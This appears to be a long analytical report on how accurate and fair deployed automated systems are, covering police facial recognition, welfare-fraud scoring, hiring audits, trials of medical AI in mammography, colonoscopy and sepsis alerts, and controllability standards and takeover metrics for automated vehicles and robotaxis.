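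The false-alert rates are less reliable than they look because NPL scaled them down from a test with 180,000 faces on the list, in which only three volunteers, all Black or Asian, set off a false alert. NPL judged the program equitable at this threshold, 55, because the difference between groups wasn't statistically significant, but with only three people, only an enormous difference would have been detectable. At a threshold of 50, there were enough false alerts for the difference to be significant, and NPL judged the program not equitable with the longer list. Whether the same software is fair can therefore depend on the threshold a police force sets.

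The recognition rate also varied with conditions, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. All the recordings come from bright, sunny days, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones. People who want to avoid the police may be less cooperative.

London's Metropolitan Police uses a different program, NEC's NeoFace. It made 962 arrests with the program between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* reports 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces over that period, or about one per 300,000, with a watchlist of about 17,000. Even if the only correct alerts were those that led to an arrest, about 99% of alerts would have been correct.

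A six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon had a similar result. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces scanned, 173 arrests and one false alert.

These figures come from the police and leave out wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. Officers also can't arrest everyone the cameras correctly match. The Straits Times' reporter watched them question one man and let him go because the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, disputes that the cameras mainly find serious criminals.

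Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. An unbiased system would produce ten false alerts with at least eight involving Black people about 5% of the time if that share was half, and about 1% of the time if it was 40%. About one Londoner in seven is Black, so the Met's statement is hard to accept unless the cameras were in areas with a far higher share, or the make-up of the watchlist explains the difference.

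The Met's head of live face recognition says no false alert has led to an arrest, but officers detained Shaun Thompson, a community worker, in 2024 after the system misidentified him. He and Big Brother Watch challenged the technology in the High Court and lost in April 2026.

British police also search stored photographs after a crime, using different software. Biometric Update reports that NPL tested Cognitec's FaceVACS, the program for the Police National Database, and found that it returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. But at one threshold, its performance differed significantly by gender, skin colour and age. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office admitted the software produced more incorrect matches for Black and Asian people at certain settings. In its *Statement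 on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In the best-known American cases, detectives used software to compare an image of an unknown suspect with a large collection of photographs, and it returned people who looked similar. Such a search can return lookalikes even when the culprit isn't in the collection.

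Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry security image to his old driving licence photo. Detectives then put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft picked him out.

The line-up added little to the evidence from the face match. The software had searched for a man who resembled the thief in the video, so a witness who compared the line-up with the same video was likely to choose him. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up.

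In 2023, Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she hadn't committed. The police chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology. He was largely right, because an officer could have asked whether any witness had described a heavily pregnant woman. But the software contributed to the mistake by supplying the wrong name.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States and found that police had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis. Nobody publishes how many face recognition searches American police run or how many lead to an arrest.

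### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud or error, and investigated those with high scores. The city stopped using the model in 2021. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later obtained the model, reconstructed how it worked, and published their findings in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

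The model used 315 characteristics, including age, gender, Dutch language skills and caseworkers' subjective impressions. The reporters entered profiles of invented people and varied one characteristic at a time to see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise a person's score.

This kind of test shows what a model responds to, but a higher score for some group doesn't by itself prove that the model is wrong about them. Checking that would require investigating a random sample of recipients. Rotterdam had trained the model on past investigations, and caseworkers hadn't chosen all of those people at random. If they had looked harder at migrants, for example, they would have found more errors among migrants, and the model would have learned to give migrants higher scores.

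The fault therefore lay in both the data and the model. Rotterdam deserves some credit for letting outsiders examine its system, which other cities had refused to do.

### Why a score can't be fair in every way

Suppose a city scores two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 200 people have a real problem with their claim, and in group B, 100 do. The score correctly flags half of them in each group, 100 in A and 50 in B. The city has to decide what distribution of false alerts would be fair.

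| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Option 1: alerts are equally reliable** | | |
| False alerts | 100 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of honest people flagged | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| **Option 2: honest people face equal risk** | | |
| False alerts | 80 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 56% | 36% |
| Share of honest people flagged | 10% | 10% |

Under the first option, an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group B. Under the second, honest people in both groups face the same risk, but an alert about someone in group B is much more likely to be wrong than an alert about someone in group A. Either group can accurately complain of unfair treatment.

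Better programming won't remove the conflict, as the earlier formula for positive predictive value shows. Writing *v* for that value and solving for *f*, the share of honest people flagged, gives

*f* = *d* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*.

If two groups have the same detection rate *d* and the same *v*, but different shares *p* of people with a real problem, their *f* must differ. The only exceptions are scores that raise no false alerts or catch nobody.

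In the Boston data, sepsis occurred in 3.9% of White patients' stays and 1.9% of Black patients' stays. Alerts were correct about equally often: 14% of the time for White patients and 16% for Black patients. But among patients without sepsis, 15% of White patients and 6% of Black patients had a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues describe the model's performance as similar across racial groups, which is true of how often alerts were correct but not of the false-alert rate.

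Which measure matters most depends on what an alert does to people. A false sepsis alert may mean an unnecessary blood test, so a hospital can reasonably care more about whether nurses can trust the alerts. For welfare investigations, the risk to honest people seems the better measure, because they are the ones wrongly investigated. The welfare figures for *p* also often come from past investigations, so they may be skewed by whom officials chose to investigate.

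### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair one

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. The childcare-benefits affair had already shown Dutch officials how badly fraud detection could go wrong. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, picked out new welfare applications for investigation. It used only 15 characteristics and left out obvious ones such as nationality and gender.

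The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. Leaving nationality out hadn't prevented this, because other characteristics can carry the same information. The developers then gave different weights to the past cases in the training data, and the gap shrank in their tests.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, so the city abandoned it.

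The main problem seems to have been the data. The developers had a few thousand past investigations to learn from, and a correction that balances errors in a small set of old cases may not balance them among new applicants. A representative council of welfare recipients had objected to the project from the start, partly because it treated applicants as suspects, and fixing the error rates wouldn't have resolved that objection. Still, the pilot allowed the city to measure the bias before the system went into regular use, and the city acted on the result.

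### New York's hiring-audit law

Since July 2023, New York City employers have needed an independent bias audit from the past year for any automated tool they use to substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring or promotion. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The central measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 28/40, or 0.7. The ratio is easy to calculate because auditors don't need to know which candidates would have done the job well. But without that information, auditors can't tell whether the tool picks good employees or wrongly rejects capable women more often than capable men.

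In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in the decision to be covered. An employer that says a recruiter makes the final choice can conclude that it needs no audit. Employers might also choose not to publish audits that came out badly, so the 18 published reports are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

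The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

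## What clinical trials of medical AI found

The best evidence on medical AI comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings than those who didn't, and no more cancers were found between screenings. In colonoscopy, AI helps doctors find more small growths, but nobody has shown that it prevents cancer deaths. One study suggests that doctors who get used to AI may do worse without it.

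### What a randomised trial adds

An accuracy study compares a system's output with the truth. Patient outcomes also depend on whether clinicians read the output, whether they believe it, and whether they would have spotted the problem anyway. For example, a sepsis alert such as Epic's can correctly flag a patient whom doctors are already treating, in which case it doesn't change the patient's care.

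In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get care with the tool, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by luck, even in ways that nobody recorded. If patients in one group do better by more than luck can explain, the cause is the tool and how people used it.

Few AI devices reach the market with evidence from randomised trials. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices that the FDA had authorised. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, and only 12 of those studies were randomised. Some makers run trials after authorisation, so the number of devices tested in trials is higher.

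### The Swedish mammography trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need the second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

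The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to switch these marks on only at the end of their own reading, and to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the other group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

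| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |

Radiologists who used AI recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so there were only about seven more false alarms. The detection rate was 29% higher (95% interval 9% to 51%).

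The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include tumours the radiologists missed and tumours that grew quickly after the screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The approximate counts in the table are calculated from these rates.

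That is 12% fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI wouldn't increase interval cancers by 20% or more. The trial narrowly passed that test, but it didn't show that AI reduces them. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) nevertheless reports that the trial "achieved a 12% reduction". Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

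### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman who has them. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery that harms her without any benefit.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer. Over the whole period, the AI group therefore had about 65 more cancer diagnoses than the other group (420 against 355), even though women were assigned to the groups at random. Chance could explain part of that gap but probably not all of it. The rest must be cancers that would have appeared at a later screening, which are worth finding early, or cancers that would never have appeared.

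The types of cancer are reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and with no spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells hadn't spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48. Results from the next screening round would be more conclusive, because the AI group should have fewer cancers then if AI leads to earlier diagnosis.

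The trial's sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. It would have risen to 78.4% even if interval cancers hadn't fallen, because radiologists found more cancers at screening. Most of the improvement therefore gives little indication of whether fewer women went home with a cancer that would soon become apparent.

The trial used one AI system, one manufacturer's X-ray machines and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had read screening mammograms for more than five years. A programme with less experienced staff might get different results if it removed the second reader.

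### What the German study can and can't show

PRAIM, a German study, took place in far more varied conditions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. Vara, which makes the software, employed some of the researchers.

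Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use the AI. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net", a warning that appeared when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. The warning came after the radiologist's own judgement, which was meant to limit automation bias. It appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, 204 of which were cancer. The study counts these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

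Letting radiologists choose which mammograms to read with AI seriously skewed the comparison, because the AI group contained too many easy cases. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis to give the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. They estimated that likelihood from who the readers were and whether the AI had tagged the case as normal.

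| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 18% more |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

The adjustment more than doubled the estimated benefit and changed the estimated effect on recalls from a clear increase to a slight decrease. The adjustment may well be right, since the researchers knew the direction of the bias and chose their method by testing it on simulated data. They also tested it on a placebo comparison in which AI could have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. But the uncertainty interval was about −10% to +12%, so this test could have missed a bias half as large as the reported benefit.

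MASAI didn't need any such correction because it assigned women to groups at random. PRAIM is more useful for judging whether the Swedish result depends on a particular clinic, machine or small team of radiologists. Both studies found that AI increases detection, which makes each more believable.

PRAIM and MASAI differ in the kind of extra cancers detected with AI. PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were in situ, compared with 23 of 76 (about 30%) in MASAI. PRAIM's increase in invasive cancers was compatible with no change. Overdiagnosis is therefore a bigger worry in PRAIM, a German study whose results don't yet include interval cancers.

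### More polyps, but not more dangerous ones

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that these systems raise the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

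More recent results are less impressive. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial at several centres whose doctors already had high detection rates. AI didn't raise the detection rate by a statistically significant amount. Doctors found more adenomas per examination with AI, but the extra ones were mainly tiny. They found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, with or without AI.

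AI also leads doctors to remove more polyps that pose little danger. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which adds costs and worry without preventing cancer. According to the review, no long-term studies have yet shown whether finding more small polyps reduces deaths. A large trial called ACCEPT should help answer this.

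### Do doctors get worse without AI?

Four Polish clinics that took part in ACCEPT introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

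The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI and concentrated less when it was off.

The study was part of a randomised trial, but this before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised. The trial randomly assigned which days had AI. However, everyone in the "before" group was examined in the autumn and nearly everyone in the "after" group in the winter, and other things changed in between.

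The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They accept that this may have affected the result. They have no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would best show whether the doctors rushed.

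The patients were also younger in the later period, but this can explain only a small part of the drop. Their median age fell from 62 to 59. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so even if the share of older patients had fallen by ten percentage points, the detection rate would have fallen by only about two percentage points. The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas than women. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower.

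Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a fall at several clinics and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". The national suspension of screening weakens this argument because it would have made all four clinics busier at once. The two clinics with the highest rates beforehand also fell the most, which the researchers acknowledge could be partly a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

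On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is better than on days without AI but no better than before the clinics had it. This could mean that the doctors' own skill had declined so much that AI only partly made up for it. It could also mean that the winter's patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had less time, either of which would have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI.

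If the loss of skill is real, it also casts doubt on earlier trials. A trial that compared only the days with AI and the days without it would have shown detection rising from 22.4% to 25.3% with AI, but its results would have left out the doctors' rate of 28.4% before they started using AI. The Swedish mammography trial may have the same problem, because the same radiologists read both groups' images, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If working with AI made them less alert without it, the trial exaggerates the benefit. Their detection rate from before the trial would help show whether that happened.

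### A Norwegian study found no lasting loss

The best test so far of whether doctors lose skill permanently comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists with*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

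| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but not the experienced ones. The six experienced doctors didn't get significantly worse after they lost access to it. Three of them found fewer polyps and three found more.

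Both studies can be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors' reliance on AI could fade once they no longer use it. The Norwegian study would also have missed a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm. Some of the decline in Poland may have been in polyps of that size, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination there hardly changed. The Norwegian results do not rule out that experienced doctors had up to 24% lower odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using AI, although that estimate doesn't adjust for differences between patients.

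The Polish result matters most to a hospital when its AI system breaks down and doctors have to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for a randomised crossover trial, which would give AI to some doctors first and to others later. This could separate the effect of AI from that of a busy winter.

### The sepsis alert that doctors answered quickly

TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) alerts clinicians to possible sepsis and asks them to confirm or dismiss the alert. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals whose alerts came before they received any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill they were, patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours were 18.7% less likely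 to die in hospital than patients whose alerts were not confirmed in that time, a difference of 3.3 percentage points.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert. The groups differ in how clinicians responded, which isn't random. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when a patient has the textbook signs of sepsis, and hesitate when a patient has several illnesses that could explain the same symptoms. Patients with several illnesses may be more likely to die whatever the clinician does.

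A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 1,000 have a confusing illness and 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the first group and 40% for the second, but prompt confirmation has no effect on survival. The patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly then include 800 obvious and 400 confusing cases, of whom 160 die, or 13.3%. The remaining patients include 200 obvious and 600 confusing cases, of whom 140 die, or 17.5%. Mortality is 24% lower in the prompt group only because a larger share of its patients had obvious sepsis.

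The TREWS study adjusted for severity and for how patients presented, which should remove some of this bias, but it couldn't adjust for doctors' unrecorded uncertainty. Prompt responses may also be more common on well-staffed wards, where patients do better for other reasons. If clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, the bias could instead make the alert look less effective than it is. Early treatment of sepsis helps, so the alert may well have saved lives. To find out how many, hospitals would have to turn it on in randomly chosen wards and compare deaths among all patients in wards with and without it.

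### Why breast screening is easier to test

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In both, the software answers a narrow question, and somebody can check the answer. A mammogram reader decides whether a woman needs more tests. If she has them, a biopsy can show whether she has cancer, and if she doesn't, the cancer registry will record any tumour found in the next two years. Sepsis has no equivalent of the biopsy, so Epic and the University of Michigan could test the same model against different definitions of the disease.

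Screening also provides enough participants to study rare outcomes. Fewer than two women in 1,000 had an interval cancer in MASAI, so a trial in a few hospitals would have had too few cases to be informative. Sweden was already inviting these women for mammograms, and only 172 of the 106,106 who were screened declined to take part.

The trial was also easier to justify because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The 342 mammograms that the software failed to process went through the standard procedure. The results therefore apply to AI that works alongside a radiologist. Neither study tried leaving the mammograms tagged as normal unread, but Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read them. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read, and 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group would have gone undetected at that screening.

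## How controllability is defined and measured

Engineers define controllability formally but have no single measure of it. Carmakers estimate what share of drivers could avoid harm after a fault, researchers time how quickly people take back control of the car, and California counts system failures and stranded cars. Robotaxi companies keep confidential most of the figures needed to judge whether their remote staff could handle a sudden surge in requests.

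### The ISO/IEC framework

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, is a 34-page technical specification on controllability. ISO and IEC publish technical specifications when a subject is still developing or experts aren't ready to agree on a full international standard.

TS 8200 describes an AI system as in one of several states at any moment. A robotaxi, for example, might be driving, waiting for advice, pulling over or parked. A controller, which may be a person or another system with the authority to intervene, compares what the AI system is doing with what it should be doing and corrects it. The controller acts through control points, such as a brake pedal or an emergency switch.

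The two basic conditions, a visible state and a working response to instructions, also apply to systems other than vehicles. Fraud-detection software fails the first condition if a caseworker can see a claimant's fraud score but not that the software has already stopped the claimant's payment. It fails the second if the caseworker can see that the payment has stopped but has no way to release it.

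ISO/IEC also advise designers to choose states that last long enough for engineers to test and that qualified people can observe, for example in the system's logs. A safe state doesn't have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and TS 8200 classifies uncertain states as unsafe. An "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or carry out workable instructions, for instance because the connection has failed.

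### One handover, second by second

Control transfer is a change of controller, in which the new controller engages control and the old one disengages. Suppose a car is driving itself at Level 3 on a motorway at a steady 30 metres per second (67 mph) when it detects a closed lane 240 metres ahead.

| Time | Event | Distance to the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The software detects the closed lane | 240 m |
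| 0.5 s | A chime tells the driver to take over | 225 m |
| 1.5 s | The driver looks up from a phone | 195 m |
| 3.2 s | The driver grips the wheel | 144 m |
| 3.4 s | The software stops steering | 138 m |
| 5.0 s | The driver has seen which lane is open and steers towards it | 90 m |
| 8.0 s | The car passes the barrier or hits it | 0 m |

From 3.2 to 3.4 seconds, both the driver and the software are steering. It would be worse if the software stopped steering before the driver took the wheel, because then nobody would be steering. TS 8200 tells designers to remove or reduce such uncertainty about who is in control.

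The transfer is complete at 3.4 seconds, even though the car is still heading for the barrier, because TS 8200 defines control transfer as handing over the control points, whether or not the new controller then uses them. After the same handover, a driver who needed three more seconds to understand the scene would not start steering until the car reached the barrier.

The specification also covers the time, space and energy a transfer takes, and its side effects. In this example, the transfer takes 3.4 seconds and 102 metres of road, and the driver behind may have to brake.

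Engineers can then verify the design by checking that the car meets its written requirements, such as sounding the chime within half a second. They can also validate it by checking that it works for its users, which here means that ordinary drivers get round the barrier. A car can pass verification and fail validation if its designers allowed drivers too little time to respond.

It is unclear who uses TS 8200. A seller of the ISO/IEC document recommends it to designers, safety engineers and regulators in its description but names no organisation that has adopted it. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies developing driverless vehicles about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the driverless lorry company Aurora follows an industry consortium's guide to remote assistance. Waymo's letter cites the same guide,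 and Tesla's cites a cybersecurity standard, but none of the seven companies mentions TS 8200. They might still follow parts of it, since many of its principles are ordinary engineering practice.

### The share of drivers who could avoid harm

The car industry has an older measure in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which dates from 2011. For each possible malfunction, engineers judge how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how likely drivers or other road users are to avoid harm. The last of these judgements gives the controllability class:

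| Class | Meaning | Share expected to avoid harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone | The radio suddenly gets louder |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | The seat moves while the car is driving |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | Anti-lock braking fails in an emergency stop |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | The brakes fail |

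The class affects how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop the part. If a fault could kill and the situation is common, a C3 rating leads to the strictest of four safety levels, C2 to the second strictest and C1 to the third.

These percentages are hard to prove with small experiments. If a share *p* of drivers can avoid harm, the chance that all *n* drivers in a test do so is *p*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 90%, a manufacturer would need to test 29 drivers without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. To show that *p* is at least 99%, it would need 299. A test in which all 20 drivers succeed shows, with the same confidence, only that *p* is at least 86%.

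ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. If a camera works properly but the software mistakes the side of a lorry for bright sky, nothing has malfunctioned, so a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies instead. In driverless operation, only people outside the car can act to avoid harm, because nobody is at the wheel.

### How long drivers take to respond

Takeover time usually runs from the car's request to the driver's first response, such as gripping the wheel or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. The studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only a light. They responded more slowly when holding a phone or looking away from the road.

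People can take much longer to resume control when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

An average takeover time can hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Suppose 95 out of 100 drivers take over in 2.2 seconds and the other five take 12 seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds, which seems to leave plenty of time in the motorway example, but five drivers would hit the barrier before touching the wheel. The ISO 26262 classes are more useful here because they are based on how many drivers avoid harm rather than how fast the typical driver reacts.

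Takeover studies tend to give the driver a clear signal, but a driver-assistance system can make a mistake without warning, as Avride's software did when it changed lanes into other vehicles. The driver must then notice the error before responding. Simulator participants also know that something is likely to happen, whereas a commuter may have gone months without having to take over.

### Why fewer takeovers can be a bad sign

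California used to require companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, meaning times when the automation switched off or the test driver took over. Journalists and companies often divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and treated the result as a measure of how good the software was. But drivers only take over when they notice a problem, so the count also depends on how attentive they are.

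Suppose two fleets each drive 100,000 miles. Fleet A's software makes 10 dangerous errors, and its attentive drivers correct all of them. Fleet B's software makes 50, but its drivers are bored and correct only five. The other 45 cause no crash because nobody is in the way. Fleet A has one takeover per 10,000 miles and fleet B has one per 20,000. Fleet B appears twice as good by this measure, although its software makes five times as many dangerous errors.

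In general, if the software makes *E* errors, the supervisor notices a share *q* of them, and *U* takeovers are unnecessary, then

number of takeovers = *E* × *q* + *U*.

The number of times drivers take over doesn't reveal how many errors a driving system made, because drivers miss some errors and sometimes take over unnecessarily. A company could estimate the share of errors that drivers catch by having reviewers search recordings for the ones they missed, though the reviewers would miss some too. Unnecessary takeovers inflate the count, so a company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt will look worse than one that encourages them to wait.

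California dropped disengagement reports in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. For driverless cars, they must report immobilisations, in which the car gets stuck and needs manual intervention.

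The change should remove many unnecessary takeovers from the data. But the data still won't include errors that drivers miss. Companies also have more discretion, because someone has to decide whether the system failed or the driver was just being careful. The DMV says stakeholders pushed for the new measure to avoid burdensome reporting. That motive doesn't make the measure bad, but it is a reason to check how companies classify takeovers.

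The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking and miles travelled among the other data companies must report. If the state publishes the mileage with the failures, outsiders could calculate failure rates for companies other than Waymo. However, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the reporting duties depend on the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver. A company's figures from before and after it removes its drivers may therefore not be comparable.

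### What remote staff can do, and how quickly

At most companies, the staff who provide remote assistance never take control of the car. Waymo's agents answer questions and suggest paths, which the car's software can reject. Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in a letter that it had never used this tool outside training.

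According to Tesla's letter, its operators can drive a car directly if everything else has failed. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. This meets TS 8200's definition of a control transfer, whereas a Waymo car that follows advice still controls its own steering and brakes.

Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares the companies' latency, which is how long data take to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker:

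| Company | One-way latency |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds for US staff, 250 for staff abroad |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
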